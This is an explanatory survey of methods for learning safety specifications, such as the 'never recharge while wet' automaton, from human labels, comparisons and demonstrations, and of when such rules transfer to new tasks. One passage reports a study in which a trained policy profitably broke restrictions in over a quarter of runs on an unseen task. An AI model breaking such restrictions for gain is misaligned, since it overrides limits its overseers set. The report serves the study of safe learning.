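# Learning a safety specification from human feedback and reusing it on new tasks

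## What a safety specification is and what reusing it on a new task requires

A safety specification is a rule that divides a machine's possible behaviours into allowed and forbidden ones, whatever job the machine is doing. For example, the rule "keep out of the stairwell" applies to a cleaning robot whether it is mopping or emptying bins. Engineers can write some of these rules down, but people can often judge whether a machine behaved safely without being able to state the rule they used. Researchers in robotics, reinforcement learning and formal verification have therefore built methods that infer the rule from human feedback. Much of the appeal of these methods is that a safety rule learned on one job ought to hold on the next without further teaching.

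### Tasks, rules and bad prefixes

Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, where an agent (a robot, a drone, a program) improves by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and returns a reward, a number that measures progress. A policy is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A run, also called a trajectory or trace, is the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ from one episode.

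The task is what the agent should achieve, expressed as a reward function or a goal. The safety specification defines what the agent must never do while pursuing the task. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone whose task is to bring a package to a target cell and whose safety specification is not to hit a building. The specification stays the same when the target moves.

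*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a precise version of this distinction, treating a property as a set of infinite executions. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, where the bad thing is irremediable and occurs at an identifiable point. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and no finite beginning of an execution can rule that out. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed instruction like "reach a charger and never touch lava" can always be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

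A bad prefix is the usual way to define the moment when a violation becomes irreparable. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) calls a finite sequence $x$ a bad prefix for a set $L$ of infinite sequences if $x \cdot y \notin L$ for every infinite continuation $y$. The set $L$ is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside it has a bad prefix. Every finite extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, so no later behaviour can repair a violation. Each run that violates a safety property therefore has a shortest bad prefix, whose last step is the moment the run broke the rule.

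The formal definition of safety does not quite match the everyday distinction between rule and task. "The robot eventually recharges" is not a safety property, because a robot that has not charged yet may still do so. "The drone reaches the target within 30 minutes", which Könighofer and colleagues list as a safety property, is one because the failure is final at minute 30. A safety specification that can move from task to task therefore needs bad prefixes, meaning partial runs that no continuation can repair, and must also be independent of the task, which the formal definition does not ensure. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses "specification" more broadly, for any set of runs of a fixed length, including sets that express goals. Two such specifications can be imposed together by allowing only the runs that lie in both sets.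 Adding two reward functions does not guarantee that both requirements are met, because the resulting behaviour depends on the relative scales of the rewards and on the discount factor.

### The robot that must not recharge while wet

The same paper introduced an example that much of the later work reuses. A robot moves on a grid with water tiles, drying tiles, lava and charging stations. It should reach a charger and avoid lava, and if it has stepped in water, it must visit a drying tile before it charges. The last requirement, that the robot never recharge while wet, is a small safety specification by itself.

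A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, can represent it exactly. A DFA is a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$, where $Q$ is a finite set of states, $\Sigma$ a finite alphabet of events, $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ a transition function, $q_0$ the initial state and $F \subseteq Q$ the set of accepting states. It starts in $q_0$, reads one event at a time, moves as $\delta$ dictates, and accepts the sequence if it ends in a state of $F$. For the wet robot, $Q$ contains dry, wet and violated, the alphabet is water, dryer and recharge, and the initial state is dry. The transition function is:

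| Current state | water | dryer | recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | wet | dry | dry |
| wet | wet | dry | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The state stays the same on steps where none of the three events occurs. Dry and wet are the accepting states, so the automaton accepts "water, dryer, recharge" (dry, wet, dry, dry) and rejects "water, recharge" (dry, wet, violated). The second sequence is a shortest bad prefix. Adding "dryer" to it doesn't change the result, because no arrow leaves the violated state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of history in this rule, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has recharged while wet. Two bits would give four states, but three are enough because wetness no longer matters after a violation.

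Papers differ on which states they mark as accepting. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) let the automaton accept exactly the bad prefixes, so the violated state is the only accepting one. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) start from such an automaton and reverse which states are accepting, so that it accepts any sequence that has not yet broken the rule. Both conventions describe the same rule. Watanabe and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that must leave a coral reef within one step of entering it, which also takes three states: outside coral, one step in coral, and violated.

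A DFA has finite memory, so it cannot enforce "never take out more parts than you have put in" if the count has no upper bound. It can represent a rule about distance only through an event such as "too close". The advantage of automata is their clarity. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) gives three reasons for learning them: they encode dependence on history, they can be combined with one another, and they keep their meaning when the workspace changes. *L*LM* (2024) adds that an automaton is well defined and can be formally analyzed, so a robot could learn "always dry off before recharging" in a convenient place and later combine it with other tasks.

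Adding up penalties for certain locations cannot enforce this rule, because the total does not depend on the order of visits. Suppose the water, the dryer and the charger each lie at the end of a corridor off one central room. One robot visits the water, then the dryer, then the charger. Another visits the dryer, then the water, then the charger. Both stand on each tile the same number of times, so they get the same total penalty, even though only the second robot breaks the rule. Discounting later penalties would separate the totals, but they would then also depend on how long the robot lingers in the room, which is irrelevant to the rule.

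Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, illustrate the same difficulty with a robot that earns a reward for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. Its position in the office does not show whether it brought coffee. Adding the automaton's state to the environment's state solves this. The wet robot's state then becomes a pair such as (charger tile, wet), and an ordinary penalty on that pair expresses the rule. A designer who already includes a moisture reading in the state needs no automaton for this rule. The policy may also need the automaton's state. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that a policy that depends only on the environment's state may be unable to meet a required level of safety for rules more complex than "never be in these states", or may meet it only by acting worse than necessary.

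Penalties, called cost functions, remain the main alternative to automata in the literature. A cost function assigns a number $c(s,a) \ge 0$ to each state and action, and the agent must keep the expected discounted sum of costs below a bound $\epsilon$. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints, where the bound is the lowest cost any run can have (usually zero), from soft ones, where it is higher. Under a soft constraint, some runs may exceed the bound as long as the average stays below it. Because a soft constraint applies to the policy as a whole, no single run can break it, and so it has no bad prefixes.

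### From raw states to events

The automaton takes named events such as "water" and "recharge" as input, but the robot has coordinates, camera images or motor currents. The event labeller, which most papers call the labelling function, converts this data into named events. Formally, it maps each state, or each transition between states, to the set of events that hold there. On a grid it can be a lookup table.

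The labeller makes reuse across places plausible. The wet-robot automaton contains no map, so if the robot moves to another building, the same three states apply as long as a labeller can recognise water, dryers and chargers there. The labeller then has to handle everything specific to the new building. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car at a junction, where "a pedestrian is crossing" or "the light is red" has to be determined from partly blocked cameras and laser sensors.

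Labelling errors do lasting damage because the automaton has memory. In the main example of Li and colleagues, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It assigns one pyrite cell a probability of 0.6 of being gold. If the labeller reports "gold" whenever the probability is at least one half, a single dig there moves the automaton into the state for "has gold" and carries the mistake into every later state estimate. Reporting a probability instead of a yes or no only partly fixes this. A robot that digs in the same cell three times and treats the three estimates as independent would put its chance of holding gold at $1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$, though the second and third digs provided no new evidence. For the wet robot, the dangerous error is missing a puddle, because the automaton then stays in dry and charging looks permissible.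 A false report of "dryer" has the same effect. A noisy labeller also does harm while the rule is still being learned. Parac and colleagues stress that mistakes in event detection lead the algorithm to the wrong automaton.

### What people's feedback reveals about a rule

People can supply evidence about a rule in several ways, and the evidence differs in kind as well as in amount.

A label marks a whole run as acceptable or unacceptable. Under a safety specification, an acceptable run contains no bad prefix, so the label also shows that every prefix of the run is acceptable. An unacceptable label shows only that some prefix is bad, not which one. If a robot splashed through water, brushed a wall and then recharged, the label alone does not identify the recharging as the problem.

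In a comparison, a person judges which of two runs is better. To infer a rule from comparisons, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, assume that nobody prefers a forbidden run to an allowed one. Write $\varphi(x) = 1$ if run $x$ is allowed and 0 if not. Then "$y$ is at least as good as $x$" implies $\varphi(x) \le \varphi(y)$. This excludes only one of the four possible combinations, in which $x$ is allowed and $y$ is forbidden. For example, if someone prefers the shorter of two dry routes, we learn nothing about a rule on wetness. A comparison can still decide between two candidate rules if one allows only $x$ and the other allows only $y$. Comparisons are worth using because people answer them more reliably than requests for labels, according to earlier studies cited by Shah and colleagues.

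A person gives a stop signal by interrupting the machine while it is running. Demonstrations require a human who can operate the system, and Liu and colleagues mention such interventions as a way around this limit. A stop provides information about time that a label lacks, but it is ambiguous in a different way because people tend to intervene before the harm occurs. The state at the moment of the stop may be forbidden in itself, or it may only be one from which this particular robot, given its brakes and speed, looked unlikely to recover.

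Demonstrations are the most natural kind of feedback in robotics and the hardest to interpret. By itself, a demonstration shows only that one run is allowed, and any number of allowed runs are consistent with a rule that allows everything. Watanabe and colleagues avoid that trivial answer by writing a safety rule by hand, which serves as an unlimited supply of negative examples. The other approach is to infer the constraints from what the demonstrator gave up. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an expert takes a detour. The learner computes the shortest path to the goal, compares it with the expert's path, and marks the cells that the expert avoided as forbidden. It repeats this until its own best path matches the expert's. This inference requires knowing the expert's goal, because otherwise many combinations of goal and constraint explain the same detour. The field therefore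 usually assumes that the reward is known.

### Two meanings of "transfer"

Shah and colleagues write that formal specifications transfer easily across environments, and Liu and colleagues write that learned constraints generalise across them. These claims can mean quite different things in practice.

In constraint reuse, the learned rule stays fixed while the agent trains a new policy for the new task. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) calls this "safety-constrained transfer learning". Its agents learned about safety in one set of tasks, then used what they had learned to restrict their behaviour while learning modified tasks in simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a robot hand. They had substantially fewer falls and drops on the new tasks than agents trained with standard methods. But they still had to learn the new tasks by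 trial and error, so any unsafe behaviour the rule missed could occur again during training.

Zero-shot reuse is more demanding because the learned rule must apply to the new task without new feedback or further training of the rule or the policy. Watanabe and colleagues come close to this. Their algorithm learns an automaton from demonstrations, and a planner then uses it to find a strategy for the robot's current map, which can differ from the one in the demonstrations. The planner still needs a model of the current map. The learned automaton describes the task, within limits set by a hand-written safety rule, so the experiment is better evidence that automata transfer than that learned safety rules do.

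A third usage involves no separate rule. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a policy received safety feedback on one type of task, Validation, and then faced another, Allocation, on which it had no safety training. On Validation it broke no restrictions in 48 attempts. On new Allocation problems it profitably broke a restriction in 27.4% of 62 runs, compared with 45.2% for a policy trained without the safety feedback. Some effect of the feedback carried over, but it is part of the policy itself, so nobody can read it, correct it or transfer it to a different agent.

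### Five conditions for zero-shot reuse

Let $\varphi$ be the rule that people actually hold and $\hat\varphi$ the rule that an algorithm learned from them. For $\hat\varphi$ to keep an agent safe on a new task, with nothing learned in between, five things have to be true:

1. The old and new tasks really share the rule $\varphi$.
2. $\hat\varphi$ agrees with $\varphi$ on the behaviour that the new task encourages.
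3. The event labeller recognises the relevant events in the new setting.
4. The agent has a means of complying with $\hat\varphi$.
5. Some way of acting achieves the task and obeys the rule.

Tasks that seem to share a safety rule sometimes do not. Liu and colleagues describe cars merging on a motorway, where the safe gap is small in slow, dense traffic and good weather and larger in fast, sparse traffic and bad weather. A fixed gap learned from rush-hour driving would be too small at night in the rain. Adding events for weather and speed to the alphabet can often restore a shared rule, but only if someone notices that these conditions matter and the feedback covers them.

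$\hat\varphi$ only has to agree with $\varphi$ on the runs that actually arise, but a new task changes which runs those are. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an example on the wet-robot grid. The algorithm learned that charging is good and lava is bad, but not that charging while wet is not rewarded. The agent still performed well because no water lay on the best path. Its performance on the old task was therefore no evidence that the algorithm had learned the rule about charging while wet, and a map with a puddle in front of the charger would reveal the error.

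Learned rewards can fail in this way even when they include the right terms. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles from their grid and fitted a reward to demonstrations of reaching a charger and avoiding lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, the best path under that reward did both. When they deleted one charging tile and changed nothing else, the path with the highest total reward ran through lava. The lava penalty was large enough only for the original map. An outright prohibition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of a penalty.

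The labeller condition requires the labeller to detect known events even when they look different in the new task. For example, a system that learned water as blue tiles must detect a clear puddle on a dark floor. The alphabet must also contain the events that matter for safety. If the new building has oil on the floor and the alphabet has no event for oil, the wet-robot automaton can run correctly and still give no protection against that hazard.

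A DFA classifies sequences but doesn't choose actions, so the agent also needs a way to comply with it: a planner, a policy trained in advance to follow whatever rule it receives, or a shield, which blocks any action after which a violation could no longer be prevented. All of these need some knowledge of what actions lead to, and a shield's guarantees hold only relative to its model of the world, as Könighofer and colleagues emphasise. Looking one step ahead is not enough. In their example, a drone in one cell next to a building has not crashed, but the wind can push it into the wall whether it flies north or east. The agent must also start in a state from which it can still stay safe, as Goodall and Belardinelli assume when they prove their guarantee.

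A safety rule can rule out a task even when the agent can always comply with the rule. Suppose a wet robot is told to recharge in a building with a charger but no dryer. It can obey the rule indefinitely by standing still, but every run that achieves the task contains a bad prefix. Neither the rule nor the instruction is wrong, and more feedback about wetness would not help. With an accurate model of the building, a planner can detect the conflict before the robot moves, and a person must then decide whether to change the rule or the instruction.

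## Asking a person for labels and comparisons to identify an automaton

A learned rule is worth reusing only if it agrees with the rule people hold, and that depends on the questions they answered while teaching it. In active learning, the algorithm chooses those questions. L* is the classic active learning method for automata. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced it for a teacher who knows the rule and can answer two kinds of question.

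In a membership query, the learner presents one sequence of events, and the teacher labels it acceptable or unacceptable. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete candidate automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the candidate and the true rule label differently. Labels alone cannot identify the true rule, because any finite set of them also fits rules that differ only on sequences longer than those labeled.

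### How L* builds an automaton

L* treats two histories as the same state until some continuation gets a different verdict depending on which history it follows. The Myhill–Nerode theorem justifies this by showing that the smallest correct automaton has exactly one state for each class of histories that no continuation distinguishes. For the wet robot, the continuation "recharge" distinguishes a dry history from a wet one.

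The algorithm keeps its answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a history, each column to a continuation, and the cell holds the label (1 or 0) of the history followed by the continuation. The rows cover a set $S$ of histories that stand for states, plus every history in $S$ extended by one event. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, wrote L* in the proof-checking language Lean and proved the running code correct. They give the two conditions that the table must meet before it defines an automaton:

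- The table is closed if the row of every extended history also occurs in $S$. If one does not, an arrow would lead to a state that the automaton lacks, so L* moves that history into $S$.
- The table is consistent if two histories in $S$ with equal rows still have equal rows after any one further event. If event $a$ and column $e$ reveal a difference, L* adds $a \cdot e$ as a new column, which splits the two histories into separate states.

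Once both hold, the distinct rows of $S$ become the states. The row of the empty history is the initial state, a state accepts if its entry for the empty continuation is 1, and event $a$ leads from the row of $s$ to the row of $s \cdot a$. L* then makes an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes to $S$, repairs the table and makes another query. Every counterexample adds at least one state, and the number of states never exceeds $n$, the number in the smallest correct automaton, so L* makes at most $n$ equivalence queries.

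### The wet-robot rule by hand

Let w, d and r denote water, dryer and recharge, and let $\varepsilon$ denote the empty sequence. L* starts with $S = \{\varepsilon\}$ and the single column $\varepsilon$. The teacher labels $\varepsilon$, w, d and r acceptable, since no single event breaks the rule. Every entry in the table is therefore 1, so the table is closed and consistent, and L* builds a one-state automaton that accepts every sequence.

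The teacher rejects this candidate with the counterexample "w r". L* adds w and w r to $S$ and gets labels for their extensions. The histories $\varepsilon$ and w now have the same row, but a recharge is acceptable after $\varepsilon$ and unacceptable after w. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds the column r:

| History | $\varepsilon$ | r | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ (in $S$) | 1 | 1 | dry |
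| w (in $S$) | 1 | 0 | wet |
| w r (in $S$) | 0 | 0 | violated |
| d | 1 | 1 | dry |
| r | 1 | 1 | dry |
| w w | 1 | 0 | wet |
| w d | 1 | 1 | dry |
| w r w | 0 | 0 | violated |
| w r d | 0 | 0 | violated |
| w r r | 0 | 0 | violated |

This table is closed and consistent, and its three distinct rows reproduce the three-state automaton exactly. The second equivalence query confirms it.

The table has 20 cells but only 17 distinct sequences, because r, w r and w r r each fill two cells. Six of the 17 are longer sequences that begin with "w r". In a safety property every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so those six labels follow once w r is known to be bad. Standard L* still asks the teacher about all 17. Likewise, every prefix of an acceptable sequence is acceptable. With hindsight, five labels (for d r, r r, w d r, w w and w w r) and the counterexample are enough to fill the whole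 table. No algorithm can identify these sequences at the outset, but one built for safety properties could save a person a good deal of work.

Besides answering many questions, the person has to judge some strange sequences, because L* composes them itself. For example, "w r r" describes a second recharge after the damage is done, and on a given map the robot may be unable to produce "d r" without crossing water. The person then has to judge a written list of events or a staged animation instead of a recorded run.

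A reinforcement learner can take the place of the human teacher. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the learner answers the queries by trying out sequences in the environment and observing the reward. In two simulated worlds, this method reached an optimal policy at least 88.8% faster than three other methods. It suits tasks where the environment provides the reward, but it has a drawback for safety rules, because the learner has to recharge while wet once to get the label for "w r".

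### How a comparison rules out automata

Shah and colleagues wanted a method for people who find labeling difficult, so their algorithm mixes labels with comparisons of two runs. The person can prefer either run, call them equally good or say that they cannot be compared. Shah and colleagues assume that a forbidden run never ranks as high as an allowed one, and they call such an order a membership-respecting preference. An answer that the runs cannot be compared gives no information. A tie is more informative than a strict preference because it implies that the two runs have the same label.

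Suppose someone prefers "w d r" to "w r". The learner can then discard the candidate rule "never use a dryer", which allows "w r" but forbids "w d r". The true rule survives, but so do "never step in water", which forbids both runs, and the rule that allows everything. The rule that allows everything and the rule that forbids everything are compatible with any set of comparisons, so comparisons can never completely replace labels. The learner needs at least one allowed run and one forbidden run from labels or counterexamples.

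Comparisons are most useful when a person can rank all the runs. If 1,000 runs are in order from worst to best, all the forbidden ones come first, and a binary search finds the boundary with about ten labels. If most pairs are incomparable, asking for comparisons wastes the person's effort.

To find automata that fit the answers so far, Shah and colleagues fix a number of states and translate the problem into Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver looks for an assignment of true and false to a list of variables that satisfies a list of constraints. Here the variable $x_{v,i}$ is true if sequence $v$ ends in state $i$, and $z_i$ is true if state $i$ accepts. Some constraints keep the automaton deterministic, and others enforce the labels. If the person preferred $v$ to $u$, the encoding adds, for every pair of states $i$ and $j$,

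$$(x_{u,j} \wedge x_{v,i}) \Rightarrow (z_j \Rightarrow z_i).$$

If the worse run in a comparison ends in an accepting state, the better run must too. The search favours automata with fewer states. It covers all automata of the chosen size, including those that express goals. Forbidding transitions from rejecting states to accepting ones would limit the search to safety properties.

### Choosing the next question and discarding bad answers

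In each round the algorithm takes two automata that fit all the answers, collects up to four sequences that separate them, and picks out the most useful label question and the most useful comparison. It scores each of these two by the loss

$$\frac{c}{\max(a,b)} \cdot \frac{|\Phi'|}{|\Phi|},$$

where $a$ is the cost of a label, $b$ the cost of a comparison, $c$ the cost of the question under consideration, and $|\Phi'|/|\Phi|$ the estimated fraction of candidates that would remain. For example, if a label costs 4 and a comparison costs 1, a label that leaves half the candidates scores 0.5. A comparison that leaves 80% of them scores 0.2, so it looks like the better buy.

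The estimate depends on how often this person will answer "cannot compare", which nobody knows in advance. Shah and colleagues therefore treat the choice between labels and comparisons as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. A pessimistic rule weighs each option by its worst-case loss, ignoring "cannot compare" answers, and a historical rule weighs each option by its average loss so far. A standard bandit algorithm combines the two, shifting weight towards whichever rule has done better. If the person keeps answering "cannot compare", the historical rule shifts the choice back to labels.

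People also make mistakes, and some of these produce contradictions, for instance when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or prefers a run they labelled forbidden to one they labelled allowed. The SAT solver then finds no automaton and returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold. The algorithm drops the answers that produced those constraints and continues. This usually discards correct answers along with the wrong one. When Shah and colleagues flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the answers in a small test problem, the number of queries rose with the error rate.

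Random flips are a fairly optimistic model of human error, though, because people can also make systematic mistakes. For example, a person might lose track of whether the robot got wet three rooms ago and judge every long run as if the robot were dry. Their answers would be consistent with one another and with the assumption about preferences, but they would describe a different rule, and the algorithm would learn that rule instead.

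### What the robot experiment measured

The main experiment uses the wet-robot example. The robot starts with the requirements to avoid lava and reach a charger, and has to learn only the rule about drying off first. The learned part is a safety specification in the strict sense, which is rare in this literature. The experiment ends once the automaton is correct, without reusing it on a second task.

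A program acted as the teacher. It had the true automaton and a randomly generated preference order in which about one in ten comparisons came out as incomparable. When a candidate was wrong, the program returned a random sequence that the candidate and the true automaton labeled differently. Shah and colleagues fixed the cost of a comparison at 1 and tested label costs of 1, 2, 4 and 8. As the label cost rose, the algorithm requested fewer labels, using an average of 2.03 extra comparisons for each label it saved.

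A standard implementation of L* needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries beyond what the prior knowledge could answer. (The hand-worked table also has 11 left after removing six, but this is a coincidence, since the implementation uses a tree instead of a table and a different set of events.) Shah and colleagues' algorithm asked more questions overall, but it needed fewer than 11 labels when a label counted as much as four comparisons. It used two comparisons to replace each label, which reduces the total burden only if a label counts more than about twice as much as a comparison. In a second domain, where a car learns how close to other cars and how long a journey its user will tolerate, each label replaced took about 2.4 comparisons.

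The exchange rate gets much worse on other automata. Shah and colleagues also tested their algorithm on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of small automata over the symbols 0 and 1. Their averages allow a comparison of total cost when a label costs 8 and a comparison 1, leaving out equivalence queries, which were the same for both methods:

| Tomita language | Labels only | Labels and comparisons |
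|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

Mixing had a lower cost on five languages and a higher cost on the two that needed the most labels. Language 4 is especially relevant here because it is a safety property. It accepts any string with no more than two zeros in a row, so once a string contains three consecutive zeros, no continuation can make it acceptable. In a six-state version of the same rule, raising the label cost from 1 to 8 reduced the number of labels from 32.4 to 23.6 and increased the number of comparisons from 34.6 to 218.6, or about 21 additional comparisons for each label saved.

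The label and comparison counts also depend on the perfect equivalence queries. To learn a five-state automaton that counts the length of a sequence modulo five, the algorithm used an average of 2.2 labels and 1.2 comparisons, but 6.4 equivalence queries. The simulated teacher taught mostly through counterexamples, the kind of answer a person is least able to give.

### L* with comparisons instead of labels

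*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) keeps the structure of L* but replaces its requests for labels with requests for comparisons. The paper's algorithm, REMAP, learns reward machines, which are automata that output a reward as they read events. Each cell of the table holds an unknown instead of a 0 or 1. If the teacher rates two sequences as equal, REMAP merges their unknowns, and if the teacher prefers one, it records an inequality. It can then check closedness and consistency as L* does, because both depend only on which entries are equal. A constraint solver fills in the values at the end. The teacher also supplies the correct value with each counterexample.

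With exact equivalence queries, REMAP provably finds the smallest correct machine. It needs at most $n + k - 1$ equivalence queries for a machine with $n$ states and $k$ possible outputs, which is four for the wet-robot rule (three states, two verdicts). Over 14 simulated tasks, such as fetching coffee and mail in an office or gathering materials to build tools, the number of comparisons followed $0.2114\,N \ln N$, where $N$ is the number of sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons, a modest increase over the 1,000 labels L* would need.

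This efficiency requires a stronger assumption than Shah and colleagues make. REMAP's teacher prefers one sequence to another only if the preferred sequence has a higher output value. With just two values, allowed and forbidden, a teacher would have to be indifferent between all allowed runs. Someone who prefers the shorter of two dry routes to the charger would in effect be reporting that the longer one is forbidden. Membership-respecting preferences let a teacher prefer one allowed run to another, which suits people better because they rarely judge a run on safety alone. Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP with consistent simulated teachers and left inconsistent ones to future work.

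*PALS* (Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026) also extends L* with preferences, but to learn a complete policy for a game. A tree search looks for moves that the source of preferences would rank above the current policy's, and L* revises the policy accordingly. The paper demonstrates this on a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. A designer supplies the safety rule as a formula in temporal logic, and whenever the policy violates it, a shield corrects the preference source. The formula could be reused in another game, but PALS does not learn it, so the paper provides no evidence that comparisons can produce a reusable safety rule.

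### How well people label and compare

Shah and colleagues' experiments had no human participants, so they rely on three earlier studies for their claim that people compare runs more reliably than they label them. Phelps and colleagues' *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment* (2015) and Burton and colleagues' *Beyond Likert ratings* (2021), on measurement in developmental research, both compare relative judgements with Likert ratings, in which a person scores an item on a graded scale. The third, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), is about reward functions, which assign graded scores rather than classifying behaviour as allowed or forbidden.

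Choosing between a 3 and a 4 for image quality is a different problem from saying whether a robot recharged while wet. When a rule depends on a distinct event, a label may well be as easy as a comparison, or easier. The cited evidence is more relevant to rules such as "not too close", where the person has to locate a threshold. Hsiung and colleagues appeal to a similar contrast between comparisons and specific numerical values. Whether comparisons are worth using depends on how much effort they take relative to labels, which these experiments therefore assume. Measuring it would require a study in which people label and compare the same robot runs.

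### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, avoid equivalence queries, arguing that non-experts cannot be expected to judge whether a formal specification captures exactly what they mean. The usual substitute for these queries is random testing, which has roots in Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). The algorithm draws sequences at random, gets a label for each and compares it with the candidate automaton's classification. Any sequence on which the two differ is a counterexample, and if there is none, the algorithm accepts the candidate.

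Mascherbauer and Aichernig proved that L* still stops under this regime, but it may stop with a wrong automaton. If it does, that automaton has fewer states than the correct one, so it fails to distinguish some histories that matter. For the wet robot, every genuine counterexample to the first candidate contains a wet recharge, and its prefixes separate dry from wet just as "w r" did, so a single counterexample takes L* to the correct automaton. The only wrong automaton L* can end with is therefore the first candidate, which allows everything, including wet recharges.

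Random tests give a statistical guarantee. If $P$ tests reveal no disagreement, then with confidence $1 - \delta$ the candidate is wrong on at most a fraction $\ln(1/\delta)/P$ of runs from the same source. At 95% confidence, 60 tests without a disagreement limit the error rate to 5%, and 300 limit it to 1%. L* may need several rounds of tests, and each round is another chance to accept a wrong candidate, so Hsiung and colleagues require at least $\frac{1}{\epsilon}(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + k \ln 2)$ sequences in round $k$ to keep the error rate below $\epsilon$. For an error rate of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the first round needs about 3,700 sequences.

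The restriction to runs "from the same source" is a problem when the automaton is reused on a new task. Suppose that on the old map the water lies off the direct route, so the robot recharges while wet in only 1 of 1,000 runs. The probability that 100 random runs include no such case is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. Even if a person labeled all 100 runs correctly, L* would most likely return the automaton that allows everything. This would do little harm on the old map. But if the robot then moves to a building with a puddle in front of the charger, every run along the shortest path breaks the rule, and the automaton allows them all. Finding the error before the move with 95% probability would have taken about 3,000 labels.

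More generally, let $D$ and $D'$ be the distributions of runs on the old and new tasks, and suppose no run is more than $M$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$. If the learned rule errs with probability $\epsilon$ under $D$, it errs with probability at most $M\epsilon$ under $D'$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. If the new task can produce runs that have probability zero on the old one, no finite $M$ exists.

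Roy and Huang's experiments show how large the effect can be. Their algorithm learns formulas in linear temporal logic over finite sequences. This logic has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and its formulas can be translated into automata. Again a program acted as the teacher. In some versions the learner stopped too early with a wrong formula, and Roy and Huang checked whether random tests would reveal the error. When the tests were arbitrary sequences of events, 60 of them exposed all 44 wrong formulas. When the tests were runs of an agent acting at random in one of four simulated environments, 60 of them exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 exposed 21. The undetected formulas disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of 20,000 further runs.

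The same contrast appears with the wet robot. If each event is w, d or r with equal probability, about 70% of ten-event sequences contain a wet recharge, and only about one in 400 sets of five such sequences would contain none. Anyone who wants to reuse a rule would therefore do better to test it on event sequences than on recorded runs of the old task. The drawback is that people must judge sequences they have never seen a robot perform.

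### Asking where the candidates disagree

Random testing is also an inefficient way to find errors. Roy and Huang's main algorithm keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far. It searches for a run on which its current hypothesis and another formula on the list disagree, and the teacher labels that run. Either label rules out at least one of the two formulas. If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent and the algorithm discards the second without querying the teacher. In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the hypothesis requires only that a delivery come at some time after each pickup, so it accepts "pickup, pickup, delivery". The algorithm submits this run to the teacher, who rejects it.

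When the algorithm compared its hypothesis with all the other candidate formulas, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 100 runs with arbitrary sequences and all 80 runs in the environments. It needed an average of 16.2 labels with arbitrary sequences and 12.5 in the environments, counting an initial sample of up to ten. This certainty depends on the true rule being in the list of candidates. Roy and Huang set the size limit one above the true size, which a real user would not know. Even with that limit, the list grew to as many as 5.1 million formulas.

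A person can also speed up learning by explaining in words what is wrong with a run. Correct explanations reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%. Wrong explanations did no harm when the algorithm used them only to decide which rival formulas to try first. When it used them to exclude formulas, the success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

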